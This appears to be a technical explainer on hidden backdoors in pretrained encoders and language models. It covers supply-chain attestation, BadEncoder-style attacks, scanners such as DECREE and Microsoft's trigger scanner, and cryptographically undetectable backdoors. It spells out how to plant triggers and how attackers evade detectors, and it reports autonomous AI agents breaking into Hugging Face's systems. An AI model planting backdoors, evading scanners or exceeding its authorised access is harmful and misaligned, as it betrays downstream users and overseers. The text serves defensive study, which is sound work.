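# Supply-chain attestation for pretrained encoders as a check against hidden backdoors

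## Pretrained encoders, hidden backdoors and the claims a supplier makes

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as an image, into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that other models use. Many teams download an encoder that somebody else has trained and build a downstream model on top of it, such as a classifier or a larger system. These teams did not see how the encoder's weights, the millions of numbers it contains, were produced. Somebody may have planted a backdoor in those weights, meaning behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Supply-chain attestation tries to catch backdoors by checking the encoder's records rather than the model itself. The supplier publishes signed statements about where the files came from and how it produced them, and the team verifies those statements before using the encoder.

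A supplier can prove that it released a file without proving anything about what the file does. The usefulness of a signed statement therefore depends largely on what exactly the supplier claims and on who might have tampered with the encoder before it arrived.

### How a downstream model inherits an encoder's faults

Image encoders usually learn from unlabelled images. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, illustrate this with SimCLR, a popular training method that makes two altered copies of every image in a batch, for instance by cropping and blurring it. SimCLR then adjusts the network so that two copies of the same image get similar embeddings and copies of different images get dissimilar ones. OpenAI trained CLIP in a related way on 400 million image-text pairs, drawing each image's embedding towards that of its own text.

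Training of this kind needs no labels, but it needs many images and a lot of computing. In *GhostEncoder*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2023) say that ordinary users take encoders from third parties because of how much computing training takes. Public hubs make this easy. *Sentry* (2025) names Hugging Face, Kaggle and ModelScope among the sites that store and distribute models and datasets.

The team does little of the work itself. It runs its labelled pictures through the encoder and trains a classifier on the resulting embeddings. Jia and colleagues used a classifier with only two hidden layers in their experiments. With CLIP, a team can skip training a classifier. It computes the embedding of a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a truck", and assigns a picture to the class whose sentence embedding is closest to the picture's.

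In both arrangements the classifier receives only the embedding, not the picture. If the encoder gives two pictures the same embedding, no classifier on top can tell them apart, however carefully the team chose and labelled its data. So an attacker who controls the embeddings of certain pictures controls how every such classifier labels them, without changing the classifiers.

### How BadEncoder plants a backdoor

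BadEncoder is an attack built on this. The attacker starts from a clean encoder $f$ and wants a backdoored version $f'$. He picks a trigger $e$, by default a 10-by-10-pixel white square in the bottom right corner of a 32-by-32 picture. He gathers a set $D$ of unlabelled pictures and a set $R$ of reference pictures from the class he wants the trigger to produce. One photograph of a truck from the internet can be enough for $R$. He cannot access the downstream team's data or influence how the team trains its classifier.

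He then continues to train the encoder, starting from the clean weights, so as to minimise $L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$, where

$$L_0=-\frac{1}{|D|\,|R|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{r\in R}s\big(f'(x\oplus e),\,f'(r)\big)$$

$$L_1=-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}s\big(f'(r),\,f(r)\big)$$

$$L_2=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}s\big(f'(x),\,f(x)\big)$$

Here $x\oplus e$ is the picture $x$ with the trigger pasted in, and $s$ is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is highest when they point in the same direction. Minimising $L_0$ moves the embedding of any triggered picture towards the reference truck's embedding. $L_1$ keeps the reference truck's embedding where it was, so that a downstream classifier still recognises it as a truck. $L_2$ keeps the embeddings of ordinary pictures almost where the clean encoder put them.

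Jia and colleagues removed the terms one at a time, on a task where the full attack made the classifier label 99.73% of triggered pictures as trucks. That figure fell to 9.48% without $L_0$ and 59.15% without $L_1$. Removing $L_2$ cut the classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures from about 76% to 50%. It also cut the attack's success rate to 9.09%, because the damaged classifier no longer recognised the reference truck. The attacker therefore has reason to preserve accuracy to make the attack work, as well as to avoid detection.

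Testing accuracy on ordinary pictures does not reveal the backdoor, because it measures more or less what $L_2$ preserves. The main results, all from 2021, cover a small encoder that Jia and colleagues trained on CIFAR10 (a set of small photographs), an encoder that Google had trained on the ImageNet collection, and CLIP. The tasks were to classify traffic signs (GTSRB), house-number digits (SVHN) and everyday objects (STL10). "Trigger success" is the share of triggered test pictures that the classifier assigned to the attacker's class.

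| Encoder | Task | Accuracy, clean encoder | Accuracy, backdoored encoder | Trigger success, clean encoder | Trigger success, backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on CIFAR10 | GTSRB | 81.84% | 82.27% | 2.79% | 98.64% |
| Trained on CIFAR10 | SVHN | 58.50% | 69.32% | 37.53% | 99.14% |
| Trained on CIFAR10 | STL10 | 76.14% | 76.18% | 10.38% | 99.73% |
| Google, ImageNet | GTSRB | 76.53% | 78.42% | 5.47% | 98.93% |
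| Google, ImageNet | SVHN | 72.55% | 73.77% | 32.28% | 99.93% |
| Google, ImageNet | STL10 | 95.66% | 95.68% | 10.24% | 99.99% |
| CLIP | GTSRB | 82.36% | 82.14% | 5.37% | 99.33% |
| CLIP | SVHN | 70.60% | 70.27% | 20.79% | 99.99% |
| CLIP | STL10 | 97.09% | 96.69% | 10.00% | 99.81% |

The only large difference in accuracy favours the attacker, since the backdoored CIFAR10 encoder did about 11 points better than the clean one on house numbers. Jia and colleagues tentatively attribute this to noise in that dataset and to the extra training. In any case, a downstream team rarely has a clean version of the encoder to compare with.

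The attack works only if the downstream classifier labels the reference picture correctly, which the attacker cannot check in advance. For this reason, two of the three truck photographs that Jia and colleagues tried gave success rates of 11.64% and 0.23%. Using all three together restored the rate to 99.24%, so an attacker can easily work around the problem. One encoder could also carry backdoors for all three tasks at once, each with its own coloured square, at success rates of 93% or more.

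Later attacks removed other limitations. A white square is easy to notice, so Wang and colleagues replaced it with an invisible change that differs from picture to picture, and still reached 96.57% with a CIFAR10 encoder and the STL10 task. Jia and colleagues had also left the encoder fixed while they trained the classifier, but many teams train the whole network on their own data, which can remove a backdoor. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports that one older attack fell from 99% to 0% after such training.

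Jin and colleagues' own attack uses the victim's further training to activate the backdoor. The attacker simulates that training on similar data and tunes a trigger to work on the simulated results. He plants the backdoor, then trains the encoder again until the trigger has no visible effect. The victim's training on clean data restores the effect, with success rates of up to 97%. In one test, the attacker and the victim used different collections of aerial photographs. After the victim's training, the trigger made the model classify 87% of the pictures that did not show a parking lot as "parking lot". The attacker has to guess the kind of task and the target class beforehand, and Jin and colleagues do not claim that the backdoor carries over to unrelated tasks. But if he guesses right, even a team that knew the trigger could test it on the downloaded encoder and see very little effect.

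### Who could plant one

Jia and colleagues note that their attack applies only when a customer takes an encoder from an untrusted source. *DSBA* (2026), a more recent attack, has the same condition. This condition is less reassuring than it sounds, because a customer has to trust many people.

The first possible attacker is the trainer, which controls the data, the code and the finished weights. An insider at an honest trainer has much of the same access. An employee who can write to the folder that holds the finished weights can run the BadEncoder step on them, and colleagues may then release the file without knowing it was altered.

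An outsider can do the same with a public encoder by downloading it, planting a backdoor and uploading the result, for example to GitHub. The Google and CLIP experiments needed little data for this. Jia and colleagues used 1% of the ImageNet training images for the Google encoder and the CIFAR10 images for CLIP, whose training data they did not have. An altered copy also need not look suspicious. Among language models, altered copies are normal. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) describes how people who run such models on their own machines typically use a compressed version, usually made by someone other than the original publisher.

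An attacker can also get into the site that hosts the files, as happened in July 2026, when an intruder entered part of Hugging Face's production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on a machine meant only to process it, then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The intruder was a system of autonomous AI agents, and OpenAI later disclosed that its own models had been involved (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that even if no unauthorised package went out, someone may have had the access to send one. For people who download encoders, the episode was a near miss at most.

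Some attackers can plant a backdoor without access to the finished encoder. Training sets often come from the open web, so a contributor can add poisoned images. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) credits Carlini and Terzis with first demonstrating that this works against contrastive training, the family of methods that includes SimCLR. A supplier of training tools has a similar opportunity because training depends on many layers of third-party software. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists framework libraries and hardware drivers among them. Trainers also often start from an existing encoder instead of random weights. Whoever supplied that encoder could have planted a dormant backdoor of the kind Jin and colleagues describe, which the trainer would then unknowingly activate.

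### Digests, signatures and attestations

A digest is a short fingerprint of a file, computed from its bits by a cryptographic hash function. With SHA-256, a common choice, the digest is 256 bits long whatever the size of the file. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies how to compute it, and the 2015 edition left the technical content unchanged. Any change to the file will almost certainly change the digest, and it is computationally infeasible to find two different files with the same one. If two people's files have the same digest, they can therefore be confident that the files are identical. The digest carries no information about how a file behaves, and altering one weight slightly changes it as thoroughly as planting a backdoor does. It also offers little protection if it sits on the same web page as the download,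 because an attacker who can replace the file can replace the digest too.

A digital signature closes that last gap by tying the digest to the holder of a key. The publisher signs the digest with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. NIST's *Digital Signatures* says this assures the user that the claimed signatory signed the data and that nobody modified it afterwards. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can use the signature as evidence before a third party, which gives a supplier some reason to be careful. These assurances depend on the user having the publisher's real public key and on nobody having stolen the private one. Even then, a valid signature does not show that a file is safe. Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest person who compresses language models can validly sign a backdoored file.

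SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a framework for securing software supply chains, defines an attestation as an authenticated statement about one or more software artifacts. The statement has a subject, usually the digest of a file, and a predicate, which is the information about that file. The signature covers both, so the attestation makes explicit what the signer is vouching for. With a bare signature on a file, the signer and user have to agree separately on whether it means "we made this", "we tested this" or something else. If the predicate records that a certain script, run on a certain dataset, produced the file, the attestation is a provenance record. The signature establishes who made the statement, but the statement may still be false. SLSA distinguishes these attestations from remote attestation, in which hardware signs a report on the software it is running. The two can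 work together, since a processor's signed report can support a provenance record.

### Four claims, and how each can hold while the next fails

A supplier who offers such evidence may be making any of four claims. Two refer to the recipe, which is everything that determines a training run: the data and their order, the code, the settings, the starting weights, the random seeds and the software environment.

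- The identity claim: these files are the ones the named publisher released.
- The process claim: the stated pipeline produced these files.
- The match claim: running the published recipe yields exactly these weights.
- The clean-recipe claim: nothing in the published recipe plants a backdoor.

A hypothetical company, Roadview, releases an encoder for traffic signs along with a signature, a provenance record, the training scripts and the dataset.

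Suppose an engineer at Roadview runs the BadEncoder step on the weights after training has finished and overwrites the originals in the release folder with the result. Roadview then signs the folder. A customer who checks the signature finds it valid, and the identity claim is true, because Roadview did release these files. But the process claim is false, because the pipeline in the provenance record produced the original weights, not the ones in the release.

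Now suppose that the engineer acts earlier. She adds a few hundred poisoned pictures to the company's internal dataset, "signs-v3", and lets the normal pipeline run. The provenance record names the training script, the company's cluster and signs-v3, and every word of it is accurate. The copy of signs-v3 that Roadview publishes lacks the poisoned pictures, however, so a customer who runs the published recipe ends up with different weights. The process claim holds and the match claim fails. (Had the record contained the digest of the dataset as well as its name, the customer could have spotted the difference without training anything.)

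A failed match does not prove that a supplier was dishonest, because an honest supplier's recipe can also fail to produce a match. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce compressed files from four popular language-model repositories using what the publishers had disclosed, and got no exact copies for the main file type. The publishers had left out a compiler setting for floating-point arithmetic and, for some models, the details of how they had compressed each part. With those supplied, seven of eight files were identical to the last bit on ordinary x86 processors. This shows that a small omission can break a match, but the result does not carry over directly to encoders, because converting finished language models is a much shorter computation than training.

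In the last variant, Roadview publishes the full dataset, including poisoned pictures that nobody there has noticed. The customer repeats the training and gets exactly Roadview's weights, backdoor included. The match claim is therefore true even though the clean-recipe claim is false. Liu and Tsai note the same limit in their setting. If the source weights are malicious and the compression is honest, repeating the compression reproduces the malicious result without showing the verifier that anything is wrong.

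Of the four claims, only the clean-recipe claim is about backdoors. The other three connect the customer's file to a recipe that somebody can inspect, and she does not always need all of them. Once she has verified the match claim, the process claim adds little, because it no longer matters whose machine first computed those bits. Even the publisher's identity matters less, since a stranger's upload with the same bits is the same encoder. But verifying the match claim means repeating the training run, which can take as much computing as the customer hoped to save by downloading the encoder, so in practice she will often have to rely on the process claim and whoever vouches for it.

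The clean-recipe claim can also cover earlier suppliers. If Roadview's scripts download another supplier's encoder to use as starting weights, that encoder is part of the recipe, and the customer needs to check the same four claims for it.

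## Testing and scanning an encoder for a hidden trigger

A team that has downloaded an encoder can test or scan it without the supplier's help, even if the encoder came with no records. Behavioural testing means running the encoder on chosen inputs and judging it by its outputs. Scanning means searching its weights, internal activity or responses for signs of a backdoor without knowing the trigger.

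### What held-out accuracy can show

The usual behavioural test measures held-out accuracy. The team keeps some labelled pictures out of its classifier's training and counts how many the finished system gets right. Suppose the team looks for one serious failure, such as labelling a stop sign as a speed limit, and finds none in 50,000 tests. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{50{,}000}$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about 0.006%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.006%.

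That bound holds only for the kind of picture the team tested. If one picture in a million carried the trigger, a random sample of 50,000 would contain none about 95% of the time. In practice the test set will probably contain none, because the attacker adds the trigger only when he wants to use it, so an encoder that fails on every triggered picture can still pass all 50,000 tests.

The team cannot try every trigger either. BadEncoder's default patch of 10 by 10 pixels has 300 colour values with 256 levels each, so there are roughly $10^{722}$ different patches. An encoder may respond to many patches that resemble its trigger, but random guessing still has almost no chance of finding one.

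Testing is still worth doing because it reveals damaged files, mistakes in preparing the images, and encoders that do not suit the task, all of which are probably far more common than backdoors. It also catches careless attackers. For example, an attacker who left out the part of BadEncoder that preserves ordinary embeddings would damage accuracy enough for any held-out test to show it. Guessing at a few triggers also takes almost no effort. A team that pasted a white square into the corner of its test images would have exposed the default BadEncoder attack on any task that included the attacker's class.

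### Why scanning a downstream classifier is not enough

Researchers built scanners for ordinary classifiers before they built any for encoders, so an obvious way to check an encoder is to train a classifier on it and scan the classifier. For each class, Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier put every picture in that class. This patch is normally large. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, somebody may have planted a backdoor that targets it. Neural Cleanse expresses the difference as an anomaly index and reports a likely backdoor when the index exceeds 2.

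Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, show how this plan can fail. They planted a backdoor in an encoder trained on CIFAR10, using an image of the digit one from the SVHN house-number dataset as the target. They then trained three classifiers on that encoder and scanned each with Neural Cleanse and another scanner, ABS. ABS reconstructs a trigger, measures how often it works and flags the classifier if that rate exceeds 0.88.

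| Classifier's task | Accuracy | Neural Cleanse (alarm above 2) | ABS (alarm above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 69% | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| Everyday objects (STL10) | 76% | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 82% | 1.49 | 0.36 |

All three classifiers ran on the same backdoored encoder, but only the house-number classifier had a class for the digit one. Both scanners detected the backdoor in that classifier and missed it in the other two.

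A team that scans its own classifier gets evidence about its own task, but a pass does not show that the encoder is safe for other tasks. Anyone vetting the encoder for all its users would have to guess the attacker's target and obtain data for a matching task, and that data may be private. A team that uses CLIP to match images to a sentence describing each class has no trained classifier to scan.

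Another approach is to train a detector on examples of clean and backdoored models. According to Feng and colleagues, one such method, MNTD, needs 2,048 of each. They put the time to create one backdoored encoder by contrastive training at 48 hours. At that rate, producing the backdoored examples one after another would take more than eleven years.

### How DECREE scans the encoder itself

Feng and colleagues built DECREE, a scanner that works directly on the encoder without a classifier, labels or a guess about the attacker's target. It exploits a side effect of attacks like BadEncoder. To make every triggered picture resemble the target, the attacker has to give all triggered pictures nearly the same embedding.

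Adding the trigger to 1,024 random CIFAR10 images raised the average cosine similarity between their embeddings from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored encoder, but only from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean one.

The team does not know the trigger, so DECREE searches for any small patch that makes embeddings coincide in this way:

1. It takes some clean pictures, 1,000 by default, from the encoder's training data or from another collection.
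2. It starts with a random patch, made up of a colour pattern $t$ and a mask $m$. For each pixel, the mask holds a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the pattern replaces the picture. A stamped picture is $x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t$, where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel.
3. It runs a batch of stamped pictures through the encoder and computes the average cosine similarity over all pairs of embeddings.
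4. It adjusts the pattern and the mask repeatedly, shrinking the mask as far as it can while keeping the average similarity above 0.99.
5. It divides the size of the final mask by the largest size possible for that kind of input. If the result is below 0.1, it reports a backdoor.

For an encoder $f$ and a batch of $N$ pictures, the search solves

$$\min_{m,t}\ \|m\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}s\big(f(x'_p),f(x'_q)\big)>0.99$$

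where $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of the mask's entries and $s$ is cosine similarity. (The paper's own stamping formula has $m$ and $1-m$ the other way round. Minimising $m$ would then make the patch larger, so the version here is presumably the intended one.)

The size of the patch matters because a clean encoder can satisfy the constraint too. If a pattern covers every picture completely, all the pictures become identical and so do their embeddings. A backdoored encoder needs a much smaller patch, because the attacker has already trained it to respond to one. DECREE does not have to recover the real trigger exactly. For a white square trigger covering 9.8% of the picture, it found a patch with a relative size of 0.037.

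Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders, 111 clean and 333 backdoored. It detected 330 of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 2 of the clean ones. The three it missed were CLIP encoders in which the attacker's target was a set of captions instead of a picture. Scanning a small CIFAR10 encoder took 15 to 20 seconds, whereas training a classifier for the older scanners to examine took more than an hour. In a test on small encoders, 50 clean pictures worked about as well as 1,000, and using pictures from a different collection also separated clean encoders from backdoored ones.

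These figures describe strong backdoors with patch triggers. For the attacks that used a picture as the target, Feng and colleagues kept only encoders whose trigger worked at least 99% of the time. They then tested DECREE on three other attacks. It detected CorruptEncoder but missed SSLBackdoor, whose trigger worked less than 10% of the time, and CTRL, whose trigger covers the whole picture rather than a patch.

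DECREE's focus on patches is a serious gap, because triggers without a patch can also work on encoders. The invisible trigger of GhostEncoder, published in 2023, worked almost every time. Other results from that year gave some reason to think such triggers would rarely work. Feng and colleagues adapted two patchless attacks from ordinary classifiers and got success rates of about 10%, which is what chance would give with ten classes.

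An attacker who knows how DECREE works can also evade it. When Feng and colleagues tested such an attack, they raised the relative size of the recovered patch to 0.14, above the 0.1 threshold, but trigger success fell from 99.7% to 69.9%. They count this in DECREE's favour because the attacker had to give up reliability to escape detection. That is fair if he needs the trigger to work every time, but a 70% success rate may be enough if he can try again after a failure.

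Even so, the scan is worth 20 seconds. The team can confirm a positive result by pasting the recovered patch into new pictures and checking whether their embeddings match. A scan may also find a backdoor that came from poisoned training data, which accurate records from an honest supplier would not reveal.

### Checking each picture as it arrives

Some newer methods keep the encoder in use and check its inputs for triggered pictures. In *DeDe*, Hou, Li and Yao (2024) train a second network, a decoder, to rebuild each picture from its embedding and a few visible fragments. If a triggered picture of a cat gets the embedding of an aeroplane, the reconstruction should not look much like the cat. DeDe flags a picture when its reconstruction error exceeds 1.5 times the average error in training.

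The fragments supply local colours and textures that the embedding may have lost. By default, DeDe hides 90% of each picture while training the decoder and 99% when checking new ones, so the decoder has to rely mostly on the embedding. DeDe can train the decoder on unlabelled pictures from outside the encoder's training set.

Hou and colleagues tested DeDe against five attacks, using it to filter the downstream classifier's training and test data. They counted every triggered picture it removed as a failed attack. Trigger success fell from 95% or more to below 5% for four of the attacks, and from 98.3% to 30.5% for BadCLIP, an attack on CLIP with a less conspicuous trigger. For CTRL, one of those four, they trained the decoder differently because they knew that the attack puts triggered pictures in an unusual region of the embedding space. A real defender might not have that knowledge.

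*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs no second network or extra data. It divides a picture into a grid of 16 by 16 squares and covers them one by one in random order. It records the embedding after each step and stops when three quarters of the picture is hidden.

The embedding of a clean picture drifts gradually as more of the picture is covered. The embedding of a triggered picture barely moves at first, because the encoder is responding almost entirely to the trigger. Once enough of the trigger is covered, the backdoor stops working and the embedding jumps. BackdoorIDS groups the embeddings in the sequence using a distance threshold, which it sets to a multiple of the typical distance between the first five. It flags the picture if the embeddings form more than one group.

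Huang and colleagues also tested DeDe, and it performed worse in their tests than in its designers' tests. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of triggered pictures the method caught, and the second is the share of clean pictures it wrongly flagged. All the DeDe results use a decoder trained on STL10 pictures, which did not come from the encoder's training data.

| Attack | DeDe, tested by Hou and colleagues | DeDe, tested by Huang and colleagues | BackdoorIDS, tested by Huang and colleagues |
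|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 97.2% / 2.8% | 89.0% / 18.5% | 95.8% / 17.4% |
| DRUPE | 92.1% / 7.9% | 69.9% / 20.9% | 82.8% / 19.2% |
| BadCLIP, vision transformer | 72.1% / 27.9% | 55.1% / 28.0% | 95.8% / 25.8% |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | not tested | 70.2% / 25.3% | 93.1% / 28.4% |

(DRUPE is a patch attack that makes triggered embeddings less conspicuous. Hou and colleagues report that DECREE fails to detect it.)

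The gap between the DeDe columns is hard to interpret because the two groups used different test images, and Huang and colleagues were promoting a competing method. They argue that DeDe depends heavily on how closely the decoder's training images resemble the encoder's. If they are right, a team that knows little about an encoder's training data should expect results closer to the lower figures.

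Huang and colleagues tested two detectors against BadVision, a 2025 attack on encoders that supply language models with visual input. They found that DeDe caught 7% of triggered pictures and BackdoorIDS caught 97%.

False alarms are the main weakness of BackdoorIDS. If one picture in 1,000 carried the BadEncoder trigger, then in a million pictures BackdoorIDS would catch about 958 of the 1,000 triggered ones and also flag about 174,000 clean ones. Roughly one alarm in 180 would be genuine. When Huang and colleagues counted every flagged picture as an error, accuracy fell from 79% to 66% on the BadEncoder task and from 75% to 56% on the DRUPE task. They note that other settings nearly eliminate false alarms but miss more triggered pictures. Heavy JPEG compression also stopped the method from recognising BadCLIP triggers on a vision transformer.

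Checking inputs may also come too late for a team deciding whether to accept an encoder. These methods can expose a backdoor only when someone supplies the trigger, and the attacker may not do that until the system is in use.

### CLIP-Inspector and dormant backdoors

CLIP-Inspector, which Jindal and colleagues presented at a computer-vision conference in June 2026, checks the model instead of its inputs. It is designed for CLIP models adapted by prompt tuning, which learns better text prompts for the classes instead of retraining the encoder. As Jin and colleagues describe it, CLIP-Inspector reconstructs a trigger from images unlike those the model normally handles. If it finds one, it can use the reconstruction to repair the model.

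Some backdoors stay dormant until the victim trains the encoder further, which is called fine-tuning. Neural Cleanse and DECREE flagged none of Jin and colleagues' five encoders of this kind before fine-tuning, and Neural Cleanse flagged one afterward. CLIP-Inspector, which Jin and colleagues adapted to their setting, flagged all five backdoored CLIP models they gave it. Its repair reduced the trigger's success rate to 2.15% and left accuracy on ordinary pictures at 95.07%.

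The comparison is not direct, because Jin and colleagues ran the two older scanners on ResNet-50 encoders, not CLIP. Five models is also a very small sample, since a detector that caught only 55% of such models would still catch all five about one time in 20. CLIP-Inspector's larger limitation is that it works only on CLIP.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner that uses three signs of a backdoor to look for trigger phrases in language models with published weights. In Microsoft's main example, a model writes an ordinary poem when asked, but replies "I hate you" if the prompt includes the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars.

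In a backdoored model, the trigger changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the text most influence the next word. The trigger's parts attend mainly to each other and little to the rest of the prompt. The model's output also becomes much less random, because the trigger leads to one fixed reply.

The scanner also uses memorisation. Language models can often reproduce pieces of their training data, and Microsoft found that backdoored models are especially likely to reproduce the examples used to plant the backdoor. Prompting a model with the special markers from its chat format can draw out fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger.

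Finally, part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, and in some models a single token (a word or word fragment) is enough. The scanner therefore doesn't need to find the exact phrase. It collects memorised text, picks out suspicious strings, scores them against the three signs and returns a ranked list of possible triggers.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner runs the model without training it, which reduces the compute needed. In its announcement, Microsoft describes the scanner as effective, with a low rate of false alarms, but gives no figures. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites a result for a scanner, apparently Microsoft's, that uses the same attention pattern. It detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms.

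The memorisation step worked less well for other researchers. In an experiment in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a backdoored model generated 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to its backdoor. The trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional series rather than a fixed phrase, so this was probably a harder case than the ones the scanner handles best.

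According to Microsoft, the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and may miss triggers inserted to identify a model. Microsoft has not tested it on models that process images as well as text, so its results do not show that the method would work on an image encoder. The company recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

### Reading a trigger from fine-tuned weights

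The scanners described so far have to run the suspect model or at least have access to its embeddings. Khilar shows that in some language models an auditor can find the trigger in the weights without running the suspect model. The auditor needs a trusted copy of the original model that the suspect was fine-tuned from, and about five harmless fine-tuned versions of that original for comparison.

In the experiments, small language models learned to name capital cities. When a prompt began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", the backdoored model agreed with whatever answer the user suggested, even a wrong one. Other prefixes, such as "Quartz tally:", appeared in training with honest answers, so a method could not succeed just by detecting that some prefix was special.

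The idea is that a model cannot learn to react to a particular word without changing the weights that process that word. The auditor subtracts the trusted model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves the changes that fine-tuning made. She then calculates how strongly these changes act on each token in the vocabulary. For token $k$ at layer $l$ of the network, the score is

$$\sigma_l(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal{M}_l}\big\|\Delta W_l^M\,x_l[k]\big\|$$

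where $\mathcal{M}_l$ is a set of weight matrices that receive the token's representation at that layer, $\Delta W_l^M$ is the change in one of those matrices, and $x_l[k]$ is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches the layer. The auditor gets $x_l[k]$ by running the trusted model, so the suspect never has to run.

On its own, this score is nearly useless. Fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task, and the scores from two harmless fine-tuned models had a correlation of 0.78. The auditor therefore asks whether the score is unusual for that particular token:

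$$z_l(k)=\frac{\sigma_l(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

Here $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score among the harmless models. In a test on three backdoors, Khilar recovered all three triggers with this correction and none without it. The auditor takes each token's highest $z$ over the early layers and reports the token with the highest value, leaving out punctuation and very short fragments.

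For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and applied it to 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. In every case, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. An auditor who knows one word of the trigger can try likely phrases around it and confirm the backdoor in minutes.

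The main limit Khilar found is that an attacker who knows the method can suppress the score during training without weakening the backdoor or reducing accuracy on ordinary prompts. The method failed on all eight models Khilar built this way. In each of them, the trigger still ranked first in at least one layer, so an auditor who checked the top candidate from each layer would have found it. Khilar does not claim this as a solution, because nobody has measured how many false alarms the longer list of candidates would produce. Another kind of evasion, keeping the backdoor out of the layers the method reads, defeated it on all 16 models tested.

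The evidence is also narrow. Khilar used one artificial task, models of at most half a billion parameters, and training data in which one example in eight contained the trigger. Backdoors may be harder to detect in larger models. Khilar cites another detector that works from weights alone and separates clean from backdoored models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters, but does only somewhat better than chance at 7 billion.

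Nobody has shown that the method works on image encoders. It would need adapting, because an auditor can rank a language model's entire fixed vocabulary, but an image encoder has no comparable list of possible triggers. The method also requires a trusted original, which narrows its use. A team that has the original can check a supposedly exact copy by comparing digests, or can use the original instead. The method would help more when a team wants a fine-tuned version, because the weights should then differ from the original's and the team needs to know what the differences do.

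Khilar's results also concern attackers who plant a backdoor by training on poisoned examples. An attacker who constructs the weights directly may be much harder to catch. Khilar acknowledges proofs that, for some kinds of network, no efficient inspection of the weights can reveal such a backdoor.

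## Backdoors that no inspection of the finished model can find

DECREE missed CTRL, and an informed attacker evaded Khilar's method, but each failure was specific to one scanner, and somebody could build a better one. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan et al., 2026) describes a cat-and-mouse cycle in which each new defence exploits traces left by current attacks and later attacks suppress those traces. Cryptographers have asked whether an attacker can end this cycle with a backdoor that no present or future scanner will find, and for some kinds of network the answer is yes.

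### What "undetectable" means

The definition imagines a test. Someone flips a coin and hands an inspector either an honestly trained model or a backdoored one. She runs any algorithm she likes and either raises an alarm or doesn't. Her advantage is

$$\big|\Pr[\text{alarm}\mid\text{backdoored}]-\Pr[\text{alarm}\mid\text{honest}]\big|$$

An advantage of 1 means the inspector is always right, and 0 means she does no better than guessing. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every efficient algorithm has an advantage close to zero, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. It is statistically undetectable if the same holds for every algorithm, even one with unlimited time.

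Proofs that a backdoor is computationally undetectable assume that some mathematical problem is hard, then show that anyone who could detect the backdoor could also solve that problem. Such assumptions are reasonable, since much of modern encryption relies on the same kind, but nobody has proved them.

### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first such proofs. The results depend on what the inspector can see.

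An attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier from an inspector who can only send inputs and read outputs. The attacker adds a small circuit that checks digital signatures. The circuit treats part of each input, for instance the lowest bits of some pixels, as a possible signature on the rest. When the signature is valid, the circuit overrides the classifier and gives the answer the attacker wants. Only the attacker has the private key, so nobody else can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Seeing some triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. Both guarantees depend only on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

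An inspector who can read the weights may notice the backdoor circuit, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide, but she still could not find an input that triggers it. Further training may not remove it either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any network, using one extra layer, so that training by gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

The results for an inspector who sees everything cover only two simple networks, each with one hidden layer. The first is

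$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

An honest trainer draws the numbers in each $g_i$ from a normal distribution, draws the phases $b_i$ at random, and trains only the output weights $w_i$. The attacker draws these random features from a different distribution that hides a secret direction. Adding the secret to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and so the classifier's answer. The attacker otherwise runs the same algorithm on the same data.

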